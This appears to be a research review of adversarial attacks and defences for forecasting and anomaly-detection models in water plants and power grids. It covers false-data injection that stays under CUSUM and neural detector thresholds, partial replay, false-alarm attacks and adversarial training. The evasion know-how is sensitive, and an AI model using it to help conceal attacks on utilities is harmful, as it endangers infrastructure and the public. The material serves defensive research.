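J is the sum of the squared residuals, each weighted by the accuracy of its meter. A two-sided check, which raises an alarm when J is unusually large or unusually small, flagged 89% to 99% of the false data and about 4% of the clean data. It needed no examples of attacks. An autoencoder trained on normal residuals caught at most 6% of the false data because it raised an alarm only when its error was large. In a separate test with noise that was correlated or not normally distributed, the two-sided check's detection rate fell to between 70% and 88%.

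These results apply to attackers who don't know about the lower threshold. The study didn't include adaptive attacks, and an attacker who gave the false data a realistic amount of noise could remove the signal that the check relies on. In the linear model, the two-sided check also can't detect an attack that adds Hc to the true readings, because this keeps the real noise and leaves J unchanged.

### Measuring the damage possible without an alarm

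Detectors are usually scored by the share of attacks they catch at a given false-alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues point out that this score is useless against an attacker who knows the detector and always stays below its threshold, because the detection rate is then zero at every setting. They instead measure how much such an attacker can change an important quantity per unit of time without raising an alarm, and plot this against the average time between false alarms. Of two detectors with equally frequent false alarms, the better one lets the attacker change the quantity less.

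The damage part of this measure is easy to calculate for the toy forecaster. The table assumes a constant true temperature of 70 °F, no random errors and an attacker who raises the readings of a live thermometer for 24 hours. Only the check limits the attacker's changes.

| Check | Reference | Largest changes without an alarm | Shift in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limit, −20 to 110 °F | Fixed | 40 °F every hour | 19,200 MW |
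| Rate limit, 0.5 °F per hour | Last reported reading | 0.5 °F, rising to 12 °F | 3,000 MW |
| Agreement of three thermometers, all falsified | One another | No limit | No limit |
| Single residual, threshold 1.5 °F | True temperature | 1.5 °F every hour | 720 MW |
| CUSUM, b = 0.3 °F, τ = 3 °F | Last reported reading | 3.3 °F, rising to 10.2 °F | 3,240 MW |
| CUSUM, b = 0.3 °F, τ = 3 °F | True temperature | 10.2 °F in total | 204 MW |

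Changing CUSUM's reference makes a sixteenfold difference, even with the same formula and settings. The thresholds here are only illustrative. A fair comparison between CUSUM and the single-residual check would first adjust their thresholds so that both give the same number of false alarms on the utility's own clean data.

Urbina and colleagues compared a single-residual check with CUSUM on a water-treatment testbed. The attacker knew the detector and under-reported the level of a tank while it filled. The controller shut the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so the attacker had to under-report the level by 0.3 m to cause a spill. With the single-residual check, undetected attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented a spill at a setting that gave a false alarm about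 every 170 minutes.

The group considered one false alarm every 170 minutes tolerable, but that is more than eight a day for one tank, and a plant has many tanks. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only eight hours of operation without an attack, or about three false alarms at that rate. Months of normal data would give a better estimate and include rare events such as maintenance and changes of season.

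Tests on the same testbed show that a detection rate can be misleading. A linear model of the water's acidity, combined with CUSUM, caught every attack in the first round. The group then designed attacks to stay below the threshold. Such an attack took less than three minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters when the detector used a more detailed linear model, and more than five minutes when it used the best nonlinear model. No model prevented the damage indefinitely, but the nonlinear one gave the operators more time to notice the attack by other means.

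An attack can also go undetected and do little harm. Cárdenas and colleagues tested three kinds of hidden attack on their simulated reactor, each lasting 20 hours. CUSUM missed them at the chosen thresholds, but the pressure stayed below 3,000 kPa. An abrupt attack pushed the CUSUM statistic to its threshold before the slow reactor could respond, and any later changes that stayed hidden were too small to matter. The most effective attacks began with tiny changes and made the largest ones at the end. They tried only these three patterns, so a better search might have found a hidden attack that does more damage.

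## Whether detectors can be made to miss a disturbance

It is possible to calculate the largest change that a range limit or a CUSUM will miss. This is rarely possible for a neural network that checks dozens of sensors at once, so researchers test these networks experimentally. They alter recordings of a deliberately disturbed process and count how many alarms disappear. The main experiments use data from water systems, and their results seem to conflict. In two studies, an attacker who controlled a few sensors hid most of the abnormal behaviour. In a third, the readings that evaded the detector usually no longer caused the damage the attacker wanted.

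### Two water-distribution networks

Erba and colleagues attacked a published autoencoder detector on two datasets. The first came from a simulated water-distribution network with 43 sensors that reported every 15 minutes. The second came from WADI, a small working water network in Singapore, where they used 82 sensors that reported every second. Both counts include the reported states of pumps and valves. Each dataset has a long period of normal operation for training and 14 or 15 staged disturbances for testing. The detector averaged its reconstruction error over the latest 45 minutes for the simulated network and the latest minute for WADI, and raised an alarm when the average exceeded a threshold.

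The attacker only had to make the detector's copy of the readings look normal, because something else caused the disturbances. The group compared three attackers. The first knew nothing about the detector and replayed readings from the same hour on an earlier, undisturbed day. A black-box attacker had recordings of normal operation and knew only that the detector used deep learning. A white-box attacker knew the detector and its threshold, and could change each sensor's reading to any value within that sensor's normal range.

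The table shows the detector's recall, the share of abnormal time steps that it flagged. Lower recall is better for the attacker. When the attacker could change only 4, 25 or 40 sensors, the group chose the sensors that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often.

| Dataset | Recall without concealment | Sensors the attacker could change | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
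| Simulated network | 0.60 | All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Simulated network | 0.60 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Simulated network | 0.60 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Simulated network | 0.60 | Those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | 0.68 | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 40 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| WADI | 0.68 | Those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

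Without any concealment, the detector missed 40% of the abnormal time steps in the simulated network and 32% in WADI. It also flagged about 1% of normal time steps, or roughly 14 minutes of false alarms a day. The white-box attacker with access to one WADI controller hid about four-fifths of the steps that the detector would otherwise have flagged.

Replaying old readings from every sensor worked very well because those readings were consistent with one another. Replaying only some sensors could make detection more likely. With 25 of the 43 sensors replayed, the detector flagged 94% of the abnormal steps, more than when the readings were left alone. For example, a replayed level sensor might report a full tank while an unaltered flow meter shows that the tank is draining. The black-box and white-box attackers chose values that fitted the readings they couldn't change.

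On WADI, recall was 0.68 without concealment. Replaying 70 of the 82 sensors (85%) lowered it to 0.55, although Erba's group concluded that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. Replay at one WADI controller lowered recall to 0.64, which the group describes as an increase. In the simulated network, replay at one controller did almost as well as the white-box attack. The sensors on a controller often measure neighbouring equipment, so replaying them together may preserve the relations that matter most. That evidently depends on the plant, and a defender can't rely on a fixed percentage.

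Restricting what the attacker could read reduced the damage only moderately. A black-box attacker who could both read and change only one controller's sensors lowered recall to 0.39 in the simulated network and 0.45 in WADI, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 when the attacker could read every sensor. Giving the attacker fewer recordings of normal operation didn't help the defender much either. With recordings from 5% of the simulated year, a black-box attacker who controlled all the sensors still lowered recall to 0.22. For WADI, the paper gives two different figures for the same test, 0.24 and 0.50.

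All these values are calculated per time step, which can exaggerate the attacker's success. If a disturbance lasts 200 minutes and recall is 0.12, the alarm still sounds for 24 minutes, and one minute may be enough to alert an operator. The group also did not count alarms that sounded after the concealment ended, when a tank might still be at the wrong level.

In a live test on WADI, the group repeated five whole disturbances, lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four without concealment and none when either the black-box or the white-box attacker altered the readings. But both attackers controlled every sensor, so the test doesn't confirm the results for one controller. The live detector also raised two false alarms of ten minutes each in seven hours of normal operation.

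### Hiding a disturbance for its whole duration

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) counted an attack as successful only if the detector raised no alarm at any point during the disturbance. They used recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), where experimenters had staged 36 disturbances over four days. The group treated these as 34 because two pairs ran back to back. Their detector used an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, to predict the next reading of every sensor. It added up each sensor's prediction errors over ten time steps and raised an alarm if any sensor's total passed its threshold.

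As in Erba's experiments, the attacker altered only the data sent to the detector. This attacker knew the detector completely and could predict how the process would develop, apart from random sensor noise. When the detector monitored 12 flow and level sensors, it caught 24 unconcealed disturbances, and the attacker was able to hide 23 of them. When it also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 channels, it caught 29, and the attacker was able to hide 27. The attacker failed to hide the other three because of the sensor noise.

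The attacker needed to alter few channels, on average 2.9 of the 12 or 3.7 of the 26. With the 12 continuous sensors, the attacker had to alter an average of 1.4 to hide a disturbance that set off alarms on fewer than six sensors, and 5.6 to hide one that set off alarms on six or more. In one case, draining a tank triggered alarms on four sensors, and altering a single level reading silenced all four. The network used that reading to predict the others, so the false level moved its predictions closer to the true values from the other three sensors.

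Counting alarms doesn't show how many sensors an attacker has to control, because four alarms that look independent can all come from predictions that depend on one input. A defender can test for this dependence by changing one channel at a time and recording how far the predictions for the others move.

Replay again did worse. With 26 channels, it had to alter an average of 10.3 and failed to hide six disturbances. When the attacker controlled only the continuous sensors, it worked in just two cases, because the replayed flows and levels did not match the true states of the pumps and valves.

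The researchers had no simulator of the plant, so they used the recorded readings as the attacker's forecast and added fresh noise to the copy that the detector received. This made the forecast unusually accurate, because a real attacker would also mispredict consumption, equipment wear and how the disturbance unfolds. The noise alone exposed three attacks, so larger forecasting errors would probably expose more.

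The attacks were also less effective against a slightly different detector. The group trained a second detector with the same design and data, then gave it the altered readings computed for the first. With continuous sensors only, 18 of the 23 hidden disturbances stayed hidden. With all 26 channels, 15 of the 27 did, so retraining restored 12 alarms. The paper calls this a black-box test, but the attacker still had the training data, the design and the method for setting thresholds. An attacker who expected retraining could leave a wider margin below the thresholds, and alterations that did so tended to carry over better.

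### When the false readings must also cause the damage

In both studies, the false readings only hid a disturbance that had another cause. The attacker's task is harder when the controller and the detector receive the same value, because the false readings then have to cause the disturbance as well as hide it.

Suppose the cold store's controller turns on the refrigeration whenever the reported temperature exceeds 38 °F. An attacker who keeps reporting 38 °F stops the cooling, and the store warms up. A detector that receives only the temperature raises no alarm, because 38 °F is normal. A detector that also receives the state of the refrigeration can predict that the store should have reached, say, 46 °F after hours without cooling. If it raises an alarm when the reported and predicted temperatures differ by more than 5 °F, the attacker has to report at least 41 °F to avoid one, and the controller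 then turns the cooling back on.

An attacker who can send different data to the controller and the detector doesn't face this conflict. The attacker sends the controller a reading of 38 °F and sends the detector temperatures and refrigeration states from an ordinary day.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, studied the harder task of making a detector miss a disturbance. They selected 18 SWaT disturbances caused by false sensor readings and searched for altered versions that would avoid an alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights, and could prepare the readings in advance. The researchers tested autoencoders and convolutional networks, which apply the same short filters all along a time series.

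In one disturbance, a false high reading from a tank's level sensor leads the controller to drain the tank too far. When the convolutional network monitored only that sensor, the search found readings that stayed high enough to have this effect but raised no alarm. When the network also monitored a second channel, the search produced readings that matched its predictions but would no longer have drained the tank too far. The pattern was the same for autoencoders. In another disturbance, involving a flow sensor, the attacker couldn't preserve the effect while evading even a network that monitored one channel.

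Kravchik and Shabtai also limited how far the altered readings could depart from the original attack. With a limit of 0.05, no search succeeded. Such limits are usually measured from the true readings, but this one was measured from readings that were already false. The result shows that small adjustments to a conspicuous attack didn't hide it, which is weaker than showing that the detector resists every small change to the true readings.

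The researchers concluded that the laws of physics and the control logic make such detectors resilient to evasion, and that operators could trust their decisions. The evidence is too narrow to support these conclusions. The paper shows selected examples and gives no success rate for the 18 disturbances. The researchers worked from recordings, so they had to infer from the altered readings whether the damage would still occur. They acknowledge that the real plant might have responded differently and that other attacks might be easier to conceal.

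### Why the results differ

| Study | Channels monitored | Who received the false readings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues | 43 or 82 | Detector only | Recall fell from 0.60 or 0.68 to between 0 and 0.31 with full control |
| Zizzo and colleagues | 12 or 26 | Detector only | 23 of 24 and 27 of 29 detected disturbances hidden |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | 1 or 2 in the examples described | Controller and detector | Evasion kept the damage with one channel in some cases, and lost it with two |

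The type of neural network probably does not explain why the results differ, since the same convolutional design looked resilient in one study and vulnerable in another. Erba's group rebuilt a convolutional detector from an earlier paper by Kravchik and Shabtai and trained it on the simulated water network. A black-box attacker, who created false readings without taking this detector into account, cut its recall from 0.67 to 0.18 by altering all 43 sensors and to 0.50 by altering four. The same attacks cut an LSTM detector's recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and 0.38, respectively.

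The difference isn't due to the data either, since Zizzo's group and Kravchik and Shabtai both used SWaT. The number of channels doesn't explain it either. The detectors that attackers evaded had between 12 and 82 channels, while the one the attacker failed to evade had two.

However, it matters what the extra channel tested. *No Need to Know Physics*, a 2020 paper on process-based detectors, sorts them by whether they check spatial consistency (different sensors agree), temporal consistency (a sensor's readings follow plausibly from its earlier ones) or statistical properties. Of the first two, a detector with one channel can check only temporal consistency. A second channel lets it also check the relation between the channels, and Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker lost the physical effect when a second channel was added.

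The same distinction explains why partial replay fails. Each replayed series is a genuine sequence, so it passes a temporal check, but it may contradict the sensors the attacker left alone. PASAD, a detector that *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) uses as its main test case, scores each new window by how far it departs from the plant's normal dynamics. Kravchik and Shabtai point out that PASAD handles a single time series, so it can't detect a disagreement between two sensors. It therefore seems vulnerable to replay on any one channel.

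Both SWaT studies also left out some sensors because normal readings had drifted between the training and test periods and would have caused false alarms. Zizzo's group removed the chemical sensors and kept the flows, levels, pumps and valves. A detector built this way could miss a disturbance that affects only the water's chemistry, even if the attacker did nothing to conceal it.

The most convincing explanation is that the attackers had different goals. In the first two studies, the attacker could pick any readings that looked normal, while in the third the readings also had to be false enough to mislead the controller. Zizzo and colleagues draw the same contrast between their attacker and Kravchik and Shabtai's.

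But a detector can miss an attack even when it receives the same data as the controller. Kravchik and Shabtai themselves cite an earlier study in which false sensor readings drove a simulated reactor to a dangerous pressure while a linear model and a neural network both classified the readings as normal. In the tank tests by Urbina's group, the controller also acted on the false level, and the single-residual check still missed attacks that spilled water. When the detector and controller share data, attackers must limit the damage they do to avoid detection, and the detection threshold determines how much damage they can do unnoticed.

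The strength of the search may also have contributed. Kravchik and Shabtai's published procedure stops as soon as the residual falls below the threshold, without separately checking whether the damage would still occur. The search could therefore stop at readings that evade the detector but prevent the damage, even if other readings would evade it and preserve the damage. A search that scored both evasion and damage would give a better test.

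Altered readings that evade a predictive detector are hard to search for, because changing a reading affects both the detector's later predictions and the value it compares with an earlier prediction. Suppose a detector predicts that each temperature will equal the previous one, and a disturbance produces readings of 70, 74, 78 and 82 °F. All three residuals, the differences between the readings and their predictions, are 4 °F. A search that treats the later readings as fixed would raise the first three by 4 °F to make each prediction match the next reading. The new readings are 74, 78, 82 and 82 °F, so two of the three residuals are still 4 °F.

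Zizzo's group found cases in which such steps increased the total residual, and obtained reliable results only with a search that checked the actual effect of each step size. Kravchik and Shabtai's search wasn't naive, since it linked the overlapping windows in a single calculation and adapted the step size, but it is unknown whether a stronger search would have overturned their result. None of the three studies ran the experiment needed to settle this, which would keep the detector, sensors and search the same and change only whether the controller receives the false readings.

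The comparison suggests that operators could give the detector the same values that the controllers act on. If the detector reads a separate archive or message stream, an attacker with access to that source can hide a disturbance without affecting the process. Using the controllers' values does not protect against an attacker who can both alter the actuators directly and control the readings that would reveal the change.

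### Alterations that cause false alarms

Hiding a disturbance is usually harder than causing a false alarm, because the attacker must keep every monitored total below its threshold, whereas a single large residual can trigger an alarm.

Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied FGSM and PGD to three neural detectors. The data came from satellites, a Mars rover, computer servers and a synthetic process. The attacker could change every value by up to 0.1 standard deviations, or 1 °F for a temperature with a standard deviation of 10 °F. These detectors treat a large error as a sign of trouble, so the standard attacks on forecasters work as false-alarm attacks without redesign.

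One of the detectors monitored ten subsystems of KOMPSAT-5, a satellite run by the Korea Aerospace Research Institute. PGD multiplied its prediction error by 5 to 42, depending on the subsystem. When the attack was built on a simpler surrogate model instead of the real one, the factor was still 2 to 26. Under the white-box attacks, the error stayed above the threshold, so the detector labelled all the data abnormal. Tariq and colleagues reported the problem to the institute, whose developers reproduced it on the deployed system. The system was offline when the paper appeared. This is rare evidence about a detector in use, although it comes from a cooperative test, not an intrusion.

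A second detector was more resistant. On the Mars rover data, its F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.69 under white-box PGD and to 0.73 when the attack used a surrogate model. On the server data, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.67 and 0.75, respectively. The detector raised many false alarms but didn't label everything abnormal.

Tariq's group contradicts itself about how the third detector performed on the synthetic data. In places they write that it failed to find the anomalies, and they report a recall of 0.5 under attack. But the plotted scores are always above the threshold, and a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1. The plots and the researchers' explanation both suggest that the attack caused false alarms. The group lists hiding anomalies among the attacker's goals, but the results don't demonstrate it.

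An attacker can still hide a disturbance by making the detector flag every time step. The disturbance then looks the same as the hours around it, and the operator will probably switch the detector off. A test should therefore report precision or the false-alarm rate under attack along with recall, because a detector that flags every time step has perfect recall.

The attacks changed all channels at once, and the researchers didn't check whether the altered readings were physically possible together. This matters less for causing false alarms than for hiding a disturbance, because an impossible combination also raises an alarm. An attacker therefore needs less access and less knowledge of the process to discredit a detector with false alarms than to hide a disturbance from it.

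### Power grids and recent work

The evidence for power-grid detectors is less direct, because the attacker in the tests by Liu, Wu and Liu didn't design the false data to evade the autoencoder that missed almost all of it. An adversarial test would compute false readings specifically to evade the neural detector. The defender could do better or worse in such a test, depending on which other checks the readings had to pass.

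In state estimation, a change of the form Hc leaves the residuals unchanged, so a neural detector that receives only the residuals cannot detect it, however it is trained. A detector that receives the meter readings can learn that a state of the grid is unusual for the time of day. If the operator runs both checks, the attacker has to keep both the residual and the neural detector's score low. In the example with three thermometers, an attacker who wants to keep the residuals exactly the same can choose only one number, the offset common to all three. Without the residual check, the attacker could choose a separate offset for each thermometer. Using both checks narrows the attacker's options, but some common offsets may still receive a low score from the neural detector.

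Most of the experiments in this section date from 2019 to 2022 and used networks trained on a single plant or dataset, so they don't establish how newer detectors would perform. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) still describe robustness in time-series anomaly detection as relatively little studied. They argue that the usual limits on perturbation size suit time series poorly. Delaying a signal slightly can produce a large L2 distance without changing its shape, so a detector tested only against small L2 changes may be vulnerable to shifts in timing. They provide a robustness certificate for a distance measure that allows such shifts.

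*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) also studies altered inputs. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT, but it tests poisoning (contaminated training data), so its results provide little evidence of how well the detectors resist concealment.

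## Training models to withstand altered inputs

The forecasting and detection models in these attacks learned almost entirely from unaltered readings. Adversarial training trains a model on worst-case altered inputs, which can reduce the damage from an attack but often makes the model less accurate when there is no attack. Developers can also add random noise to the training data, penalise large weights or clean the inputs before the model uses them.

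### Minimising the worst error

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the smallest average squared error over the training windows. Adversarial training replaces each window's error with the worst error an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over w: the average of [max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of (y − f(x + δ))²]

Here y is the true value that followed the window x. For a load forecaster, training repeats four steps:

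1. Take a batch of past windows and the demand that followed each one.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use PGD to find a damaging perturbation for each window.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to bring the forecasts for the altered windows closer to the true demand.
4. Return to step 1, because the old perturbations may not be the worst ones for the new weights.

Step 3 treats the perturbations as constants, although they depend on the weights. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos and Andrianesis, 2025) notes that Danskin's theorem justifies this if the search has found the unique worst perturbation. PGD may not find it, but developers use the method anyway. If PGD regularly misses the worst perturbations, the model learns to resist only the weaker ones.

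The search also requires much more computation. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one. A low worst-case error in training also does not guarantee a low one in use. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out that the error under attack is often much larger on new data than in training.

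### The linear case

For a linear forecaster, a formula replaces the search. Let r = y − w·x be the error on clean data, leaving out the constant b, and let S = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. An L∞ budget lets the attacker shift the forecast by up to ε × S in either direction, so the worst error is |r| + ε × S, and squaring it gives:

worst squared error = (|y − w·x| + ε × S)² = r² + 2ε|r|S + ε²S²

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The other two grow with S, so training shrinks a weight whenever doing so lowers them by more than it raises the squared error. The total is also convex in the weights, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

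Lasso, a standard regression method, adds a constant multiple of S to the squared error and has an effect similar to that of adversarial training. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights. Both set some weights to exactly zero, and *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that this property of adversarial training had not been clearly stated before. With an L2 budget, the square root of the sum of the squared weights replaces S, and adversarial training resembles ridge regression, which shrinks weights but seldom sets any to zero.

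Zero weights can be a problem when the inputs are sensors. Suppose one forecaster puts a weight of 480 on a single reading and zero on the rest, while the toy forecaster puts 20 on each of 24. Both have S = 480, so they are equally robust under the L∞ budget used in training. But an attacker who can raise only that single reading, by 9 °F, shifts the first forecast by 4,320 MW and the toy forecast by 180 MW. A developer who expects an attacker to control few channels should train against that attacker rather than against small changes to every reading.

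Training against too large a budget makes the forecaster useless. Suppose demand rises by 480 MW for each °F, and each day is 5 °F warmer or cooler than average throughout, so that demand is 2,400 MW above or below average. If the budget is ε and the forecaster has nonnegative weights that add up to S (at most 480), its worst error is 2,400 − 5S + εS. When ε is below 5 °F, S = 480 gives the lowest worst error. Above 5 °F, the best choice is S = 0, which makes the model immune to altered temperatures only because it ignores temperature and predicts average demand every day. Ribeiro's group derived the general threshold at which all the weights become zero.

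### When a less accurate forecaster is the better choice

Suppose a utility has two linear forecasters. Forecaster A has an average clean error of 100 MW, and its absolute weights add up to 480 MW per °F. Forecaster B, which was adversarially trained, has an average clean error of 160 MW, and its absolute weights add up to 240 MW per °F. An attacker who can change each temperature reading by up to ε °F can increase the size of the error in every window by ε times this sum, so the worst average error is 100 + 480ε MW for A and 160 + 240ε MW for B.

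| Budget | Worst error, A | Worst error, B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 MW | 160 MW |
| 0.1 °F | 148 MW | 184 MW |
| 0.25 °F | 220 MW | 220 MW |
| 1 °F | 580 MW | 400 MW |

A is better for budgets below 0.25 °F and B for budgets above it, so the utility needs a budget it can justify before choosing between them. If the only limit is the thermometer's rated accuracy of 1 °F, B is the safer choice. The CUSUM input check with a true reference allowed changes of 10.2 °F in total over 24 hours. At that limit, if each model spreads its weights equally, the worst error is 304 MW for A and 262 MW for B. If the utility could tighten the check to allow less than 6 °F in total, A would become the better forecaster.

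The frequency of attacks matters too. B's error is 60 MW larger in an hour without an attack and 180 MW smaller in an hour with a 1 °F attack. Its average error over a year is therefore lower only if attacks affect more than a quarter of all hours, which is hard to imagine. The case for B depends on how much harm a few large errors would do. With 500 MW in reserve, for example, the utility could cover an error of 400 MW but not one of 580 MW.

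A model's accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to its robustness. *TS-Fault* (2026) compares 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, which are not attacks, and reports a correlation of −0.54 between their ranks for clean accuracy and robustness. iTransformer ranked third on clean data and last for robustness, while TimesFM fell from second to 18th. The three most robust models were older designs (TCN, LSTM and GRU) that ranked between 12th and 16th on clean data.

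That ranking uses the relative increase in error, which favours models that were already inaccurate. At a budget of 0.1 °F, A's error grows by 48% and B's by 15%, but A's error is still smaller than B's. Ranking the 21 models by their average error on faulty data changes the order and puts the foundation models last. Accuracy on clean data didn't predict robustness on that measure either.

### Noise, penalties and input cleaning

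Noise augmentation adds random errors to the training windows and leaves the true future values unchanged. For a linear forecaster and independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared error becomes:

r² + σ² × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

Noise augmentation penalises the sum of the squared weights, as ridge regression does. With σ = 1 °F, the penalty is 9,600 for the toy forecaster and 230,400 for the one that puts all its weight on a single reading, so noise augmentation strongly favours the toy forecaster. However, an attacker who can change every reading by 1 °F can shift either forecast by 480 MW. Noise augmentation helps against such an attacker only if it also reduces S.

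Lasso penalises S directly. A neural network has no single set of weights for its inputs, but a developer can instead penalise the slopes of its forecast at each training window. This gradient penalty adds a multiple of |g₁| + … + |gₙ| to the training error, where gᵢ is the slope of the forecast with respect to reading i. Multiplying the sum by ε gives a first estimate of how far FGSM could shift the forecast, so the penalty works like adversarial training without a search for altered inputs.

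The estimate fails where the slopes change within the range of inputs the budget allows. The forecaster whose predicted load rises on either side of 65 °F has zero slopes at exactly 65 °F, so a gradient penalty would be zero there.

Input cleaning changes the readings before they reach the forecaster, without changing the forecaster itself. Smoothing, for example, replaces each reading with an average or median of its neighbours. A median of three readings removes a single 9 °F spike from an otherwise steady series, but a 1 °F offset on every reading passes through unchanged.

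A linear forecaster applied to averaged readings is still linear, so the same formula for the worst error applies. Suppose the weights alternate between +20 and −20, and the utility replaces each pair of readings with its average. The two weights in each pair then cancel, so neither a perturbation nor a real change in temperature can move the forecast.

A denoising network learns to rebuild clean windows from noisy copies. Diffusion purification first adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in many small steps, to produce a plausible clean window. Both methods push unusual windows towards the patterns in their training data. A false but ordinary warm day already fits those patterns, so neither method is likely to correct it. The randomness and the many steps don't rule out gradient attacks, since the attack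 on GenCast approximated 40 random steps with two.

The defences differ in what they cost and what they lose when nobody is attacking.

| Defence | Extra computation | Main loss on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | One gradient calculation per search step, in training only | Accuracy that depends on large weights |
| Noise augmentation | Almost none | Response to small real changes |
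| Weight penalty | Almost none | Accuracy that depends on large weights |
| Gradient penalty | Differentiating the slopes at every weight update | Response to real changes |
| Smoothing | Almost none | Short real events; averages of past readings also lag |
| Denoising network | A second network to train and run | Rare but real conditions |
| Diffusion purification | Many network runs per forecast | Rare conditions, plus random variation in the forecasts |

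### Measured results for forecasters

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) includes an early comparison of several defences. Its neural network predicted ten related series at once. The attacker could alter the histories of some series, but not of the series whose forecast was the target.

For adversarial training, Liu's group trained a second model to generate random perturbations that affect only a few series. The group compared this with noise augmentation and with randomised smoothing, which averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of a window. The table shows the weighted quantile loss, which measures how far the predicted range of outcomes is from the true value, so lower is better.

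| Data | Series altered | No defence | Noise augmentation | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | None | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic | Up to 7 | 0.353 | 0.289 | 0.282 | 0.185 |
| Electricity | None | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity | 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity | 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| Electricity | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

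Adversarial training almost cancelled the attack on the traffic data. On the electricity data, it gave the lowest loss when the attacker altered nine series, but that loss was still nearly three times its value on clean data. When the attacker altered only one electricity series, every defence did worse than no defence. When the attacker altered three, adversarial training did worst of all.

Some of this irregularity must come from the attacks. The loss for adversarial training fell from 0.808 to 0.527 when the attacker could alter five electricity series instead of three. An attacker with access to five series can always leave two unchanged, so the five-series search must have missed at least one perturbation more damaging than the one it found.

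All three defences improved the forecasts on clean data, although such defences usually make them worse. The undefended network had probably overfitted, learning accidental details of its training data. Part of the benefit under attack may therefore come from better forecasting in general rather than greater resistance to altered inputs.

The same question applies to the results that Anand and Pappas published in 2026. They trained SpaceTime on clean data, then attacked it with PGD, stopping each attack when a detector would have raised an alarm. They then continued training on the altered windows, with the true future values as targets. A particular detector, rather than an arbitrary budget, therefore limited how much the attack could alter the inputs. The table gives the mean absolute error before and after the additional training, with an autoencoder as the detector.

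| Dataset | Clean error, before → after | Error under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 |

The error under attack fell by 5%, 16% and 3%. On river flow, the clean error fell by much more than the error under attack, so the error added by the attack rose from 1.44 to 2.75. The retrained model was more accurate both with and without the attack, but more sensitive to it. Training another copy of the model for the same extra amount on clean data would show how much the altered windows contributed. The published results don't include the retrained model's performance against the gradient-free method, which had done far more damage than PGD on US births.

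Anand and Pappas also report up to 10% lower error under attack on electricity data, but this figure compares two adversarially trained models after dividing each one's error by the size of the attack. Before this division, the error was 225 for the model trained against the detector's limit and 154 for the one trained with an ordinary budget, because the first faced larger attacks. The 10% figure is meaningful only if error grows in proportion to the size of the attack.

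Stratigakos and Andrianesis trained wind-power forecasters to handle missing inputs instead of false ones. Their search repeatedly removes the input whose absence raises the error most, until it reaches a set limit. They warn that a high limit makes the forecaster too conservative. To reduce this, they let the weights depend on which inputs are missing and learned separate weights for different groups of cases. Training a separate model for every combination of missing inputs would be impractical, since 24 inputs have about 16.8 million combinations.

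For forecasts from 15 minutes to four hours ahead, when only the latest reading was missing, the method did about as well as filling the gaps. It did significantly better when data were missing for longer. The forecaster has to know which inputs are missing, and during an attack it may not know which readings are false. But the method could help a utility whose input checks discard suspicious readings.

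### Detectors without attacks to learn from

A forecaster's training data include the correct output for every altered window, which is the value that actually followed. An anomaly detector, however, usually learns only from normal operation. To train it to detect disturbances that an attacker is concealing, a developer would need examples of disturbances for a simulated attacker to hide, and most plants have recorded few or none.

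Power grids are a partial exception, because developers can use the formula Hc to generate as much false data as they want. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studied detectors trained on labelled examples of normal and false data. It concluded from analysis and simulations that adversarial training could not adequately protect these detectors against an attacker who knew them completely. The paper's defence inserts random padding into the input during both training and use, so an alteration that works with one padding may not work with the next. In simulations of a 118-node grid, this defence made the attacks much less effective and barely affected detection of ordinary false data. Random defences need testing with adaptive attacks, which can look for alterations that work across many paddings.

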